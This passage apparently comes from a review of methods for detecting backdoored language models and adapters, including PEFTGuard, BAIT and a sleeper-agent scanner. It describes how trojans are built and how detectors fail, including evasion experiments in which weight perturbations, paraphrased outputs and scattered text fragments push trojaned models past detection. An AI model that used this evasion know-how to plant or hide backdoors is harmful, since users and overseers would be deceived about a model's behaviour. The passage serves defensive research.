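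Most of the benefit of these two changes seems to come from a better cut-off. When sentence structure was the unseen trigger, a single detector trained with the penalty had 68% accuracy and an AUC of 0.97. Averaging three of them raised the accuracy to 91%, but the AUC only to 0.99.

This is good evidence that a learned detector can find triggers missing from its training set. A biblical writing style has little in common with the word "cf", and nobody built a connection between them into the detector. But every trojan in the test was designed to make Llama-2-7B answer "World". The detector could have learned how an adapter changes when the model gives that answer too often. Sun and colleagues could test this by also varying the target category.

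The penalty is another case of designers deciding what a detector should ignore. ArcGen's designers chose architecture and PEFTGuard's chose the trigger, both after seeing the original detector fail.

### Unseen adapter types and base models

PEFTGuard works well on close variants of the adapters it was trained on. After training only on LoRA adapters of rank 256, it had at least 99% accuracy on the related types QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA. It also had at least 96% accuracy on LoRA adapters with ranks from 8 to 2,048.

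AdaLoRA was the exception, with an accuracy of 50% and an AUC of 0.000. Every clean adapter scored higher than every trojaned one, so the detector separated the two groups but ranked them in the reverse order. Sun and colleagues suspect that AdaLoRA's changing rank alters the pattern a trojan leaves. The detector's perfect scores on QLoRA did not predict this failure.

Sun and colleagues report no test on an unseen base model. Their detectors reached an AUC of 1.00 on all seven base models, but they trained a separate detector for each. A detector for Llama-2-7B can't accept an adapter whose weight matrices have a different size. They also shrank the adapters of different models to a common size and trained one detector on all of them. They say this detector still performed well on those models, but that its effectiveness on unknown ones needs further investigation.

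Yu and colleagues list PEFTGuard among detectors evaluated only on fixed combinations of dataset, model and trojan. This criticism is fair for base models but too harsh for triggers and adapter types, which Sun and colleagues varied.

A detector that reads only adapters will also miss trojans in the base model, including architectural ones. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reports that architectural trojans can survive complete retraining on clean data and that researchers have demonstrated similar structures in language models.

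### Evading PEFTGuard

PADBench is public, so an attacker can train a copy of the detector and test attacks on it. Sun and colleagues tried this with film-review adapters. Random noise never evaded the detector, but small, deliberate changes to the weights did. One method got 65% of trojaned adapters past the detector while accuracy on clean reviews stayed at 97%, though the trigger's average success rate fell from nearly 100% to 79%.

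The team concludes that evasion has a considerable downside for the attacker, since stronger changes did more damage. I think the team underestimates the attack. Many attackers would accept a trigger that works four times in five if it had a good chance of passing inspection, especially since users wouldn't notice any loss of quality.

### BAIT searches for the output

BAIT is a hand-designed detector that searches for the text the attacker wants the model to produce, rather than for the trigger. It assumes that this text is always the same. To learn the trojan, the model has to learn which token follows which in the attacker's text. Shen and colleagues argue that the model will then continue the text when given its first token, even without the trigger.

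They support this with a lower bound. Let Q(t) be the average probability, over all prompts, that the model produces token t of the attacker's text when the earlier tokens are already in place. Then, approximately,

Q(t) ≥ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m)) / (V − 1)]

ε is the poisoned share of the training data, m is the length of the attacker's text in tokens, and V is the vocabulary size. α is the average probability of the attacker's whole text when the trigger is present, and β is the same average for normal answers to clean prompts.

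In the team's example, ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10. For the tenth token, the numerator is 0.01 × 0.8² = 0.0064. The first term in the denominator is 0.01 × 0.8^0.9 = 0.0082, and the second is negligible. The bound is therefore about 0.78, even though only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

The second term is tiny because the formula spreads a clean answer's remaining probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. Real language is less even because some words commonly follow others. The derivation also assumes that the attacker's text never appears in the clean data. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in practice and that measured values can therefore fall below the bound.

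Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe much the same effect, which they call "sequence lock". They found that trojaned language models produce the attacker's text with abnormally high and consistent confidence.

### The search step by step

The defender needs about 20 clean prompts and the model's next-token probabilities. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token. It appends the token to each prompt and averages the resulting next-token probabilities across the prompts.

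BAIT's next step depends on the entropy of those averages, which is low when one token is much more likely than the rest and high when many are about equally likely. If the entropy is at least 1, BAIT discards that first token. If it is at most 0.5, BAIT takes the most likely next token and continues. In between, it looks one step past each of the five most likely tokens and chooses the one with the most confident continuation.

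Shen and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose hidden output was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so a search that always took the most likely token produced a sentence about looking for a web developer. Looking one step ahead fixed this, because the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, whereas "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99.

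BAIT scores each finished sequence by the average probability of its tokens after the first, and flags the model if the highest score is above 0.9. The team chose all these settings by hand, and the detector learns nothing from other models.

### BAIT's results, including the TrojAI round

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. On 122 open models with seven or eight billion parameters, its average AUC was 0.98. At the cut-off of 0.9, it missed one trojaned model and flagged one clean model. A scan took 13 minutes on average, but much longer for models with large vocabularies, because BAIT has to try every token.

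BAIT also correctly classified all 20 larger models, which had between 27 and 70 billion parameters and included three trojaned and two clean models from each of four families. Five models per family is a very small test, but getting all 20 right with a fixed cut-off is hard to do by luck. The team also trained trojans into three OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT flagged all three, although the service revealed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. The newest models in the PEFTGuard and BAIT papers date from 2024, so neither paper is evidence about current frontier models.

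TrojAI began working on large language models after Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023. Twelve of BAIT's test models came from TrojAI's Round 19. They were versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat with random sentences of 5 to 20 words as both triggers and outputs. BAIT's designers report that it came first in the round with an AUC of 1.00, while the five adapted search methods scored between 0.58 and 0.67 on the same models. Reese and colleagues list Shen and Cheng as members of one of TrojAI's contractor teams.

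If half of the twelve models were trojaned, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of a perfect AUC, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the round suited BAIT, which looks for exactly the kind of fixed output sentence that these trojans produced. BAIT also needs no training, and twelve models would be far too few to train a method like the linear classifier. Learned rules had done well on TrojAI's earlier question-answering models, but those were much smaller and came with more examples.

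Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved security challenge, partly because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. In principle, such triggers needn't be a problem for BAIT, which never looks for the trigger, but it does have trouble when the output varies.

### Trojans without a fixed output

Shen and colleagues tested this weakness themselves. They wrote up to 20 paraphrases of one propaganda sentence and trained models to output one at random whenever the trigger appeared. When 10% of the training data was poisoned, the trigger worked only about half the time, and the two models scored 0.84 and 0.53, so BAIT missed both. With 20% poisoned, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time, but both models scored above 0.94 and BAIT detected them.

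An attacker can also scatter pieces of the text through normal answers, which teaches the model not to continue the text without the trigger. In one such model, 20% of the training data carried the trojan and another 20% contained the scattered pieces. The trigger worked 91% of the time, and the model scored 0.89, just below the cut-off. But its score on clean prompts fell by a third, and it sometimes produced the attacker's text with no trigger present.

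BAIT may also work poorly on models that write code. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), BAIT flags a model when it finds a sequence that stays the same whatever the prompt. An insecure line of code can begin like many harmless ones and vary with the surrounding program, so BAIT may find no such sequence.

One-word outputs should be difficult for BAIT too. The trojans in PEFTGuard's news adapters make the model answer "World", which leaves no later words for the search to predict. A clean news classifier also stops after "World", so the two would look alike to BAIT. PEFTGuard's toxic-text trojans don't produce a fixed sentence either, and PEFTGuard detected them perfectly after training on others of the same kind. The learned detector has an advantage here because its designers didn't have to describe the harmful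 output in a rule, though they did have to produce hundreds of examples of it. Neither team tested the other's detector, so we don't know how much worse BAIT would do on these adapters.

### A scanner for sleeper agents

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues use different side effects of poisoning to detect sleeper agents, a kind of trojaned language model. They found that these models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so a defender can get a model to reveal some of them. They also found that a trigger produces unusual patterns in the model's output probabilities and in its attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier tokens influence the next one. Their scanner uses both findings and assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

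Extracting a memorised example avoids the search through 10³¹ possible outputs, but it replaces BAIT's assumption with the assumption that the model has memorised the poisoned text well enough to repeat it. The same paper cites work by Souly and colleagues showing that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples is enough to trojan even large models. As training sets grow, those examples could become a far smaller share of the data than the 1% to 10% in most of BAIT's test models. An attacker who edits the weights directly may leave no poisoned text to extract.
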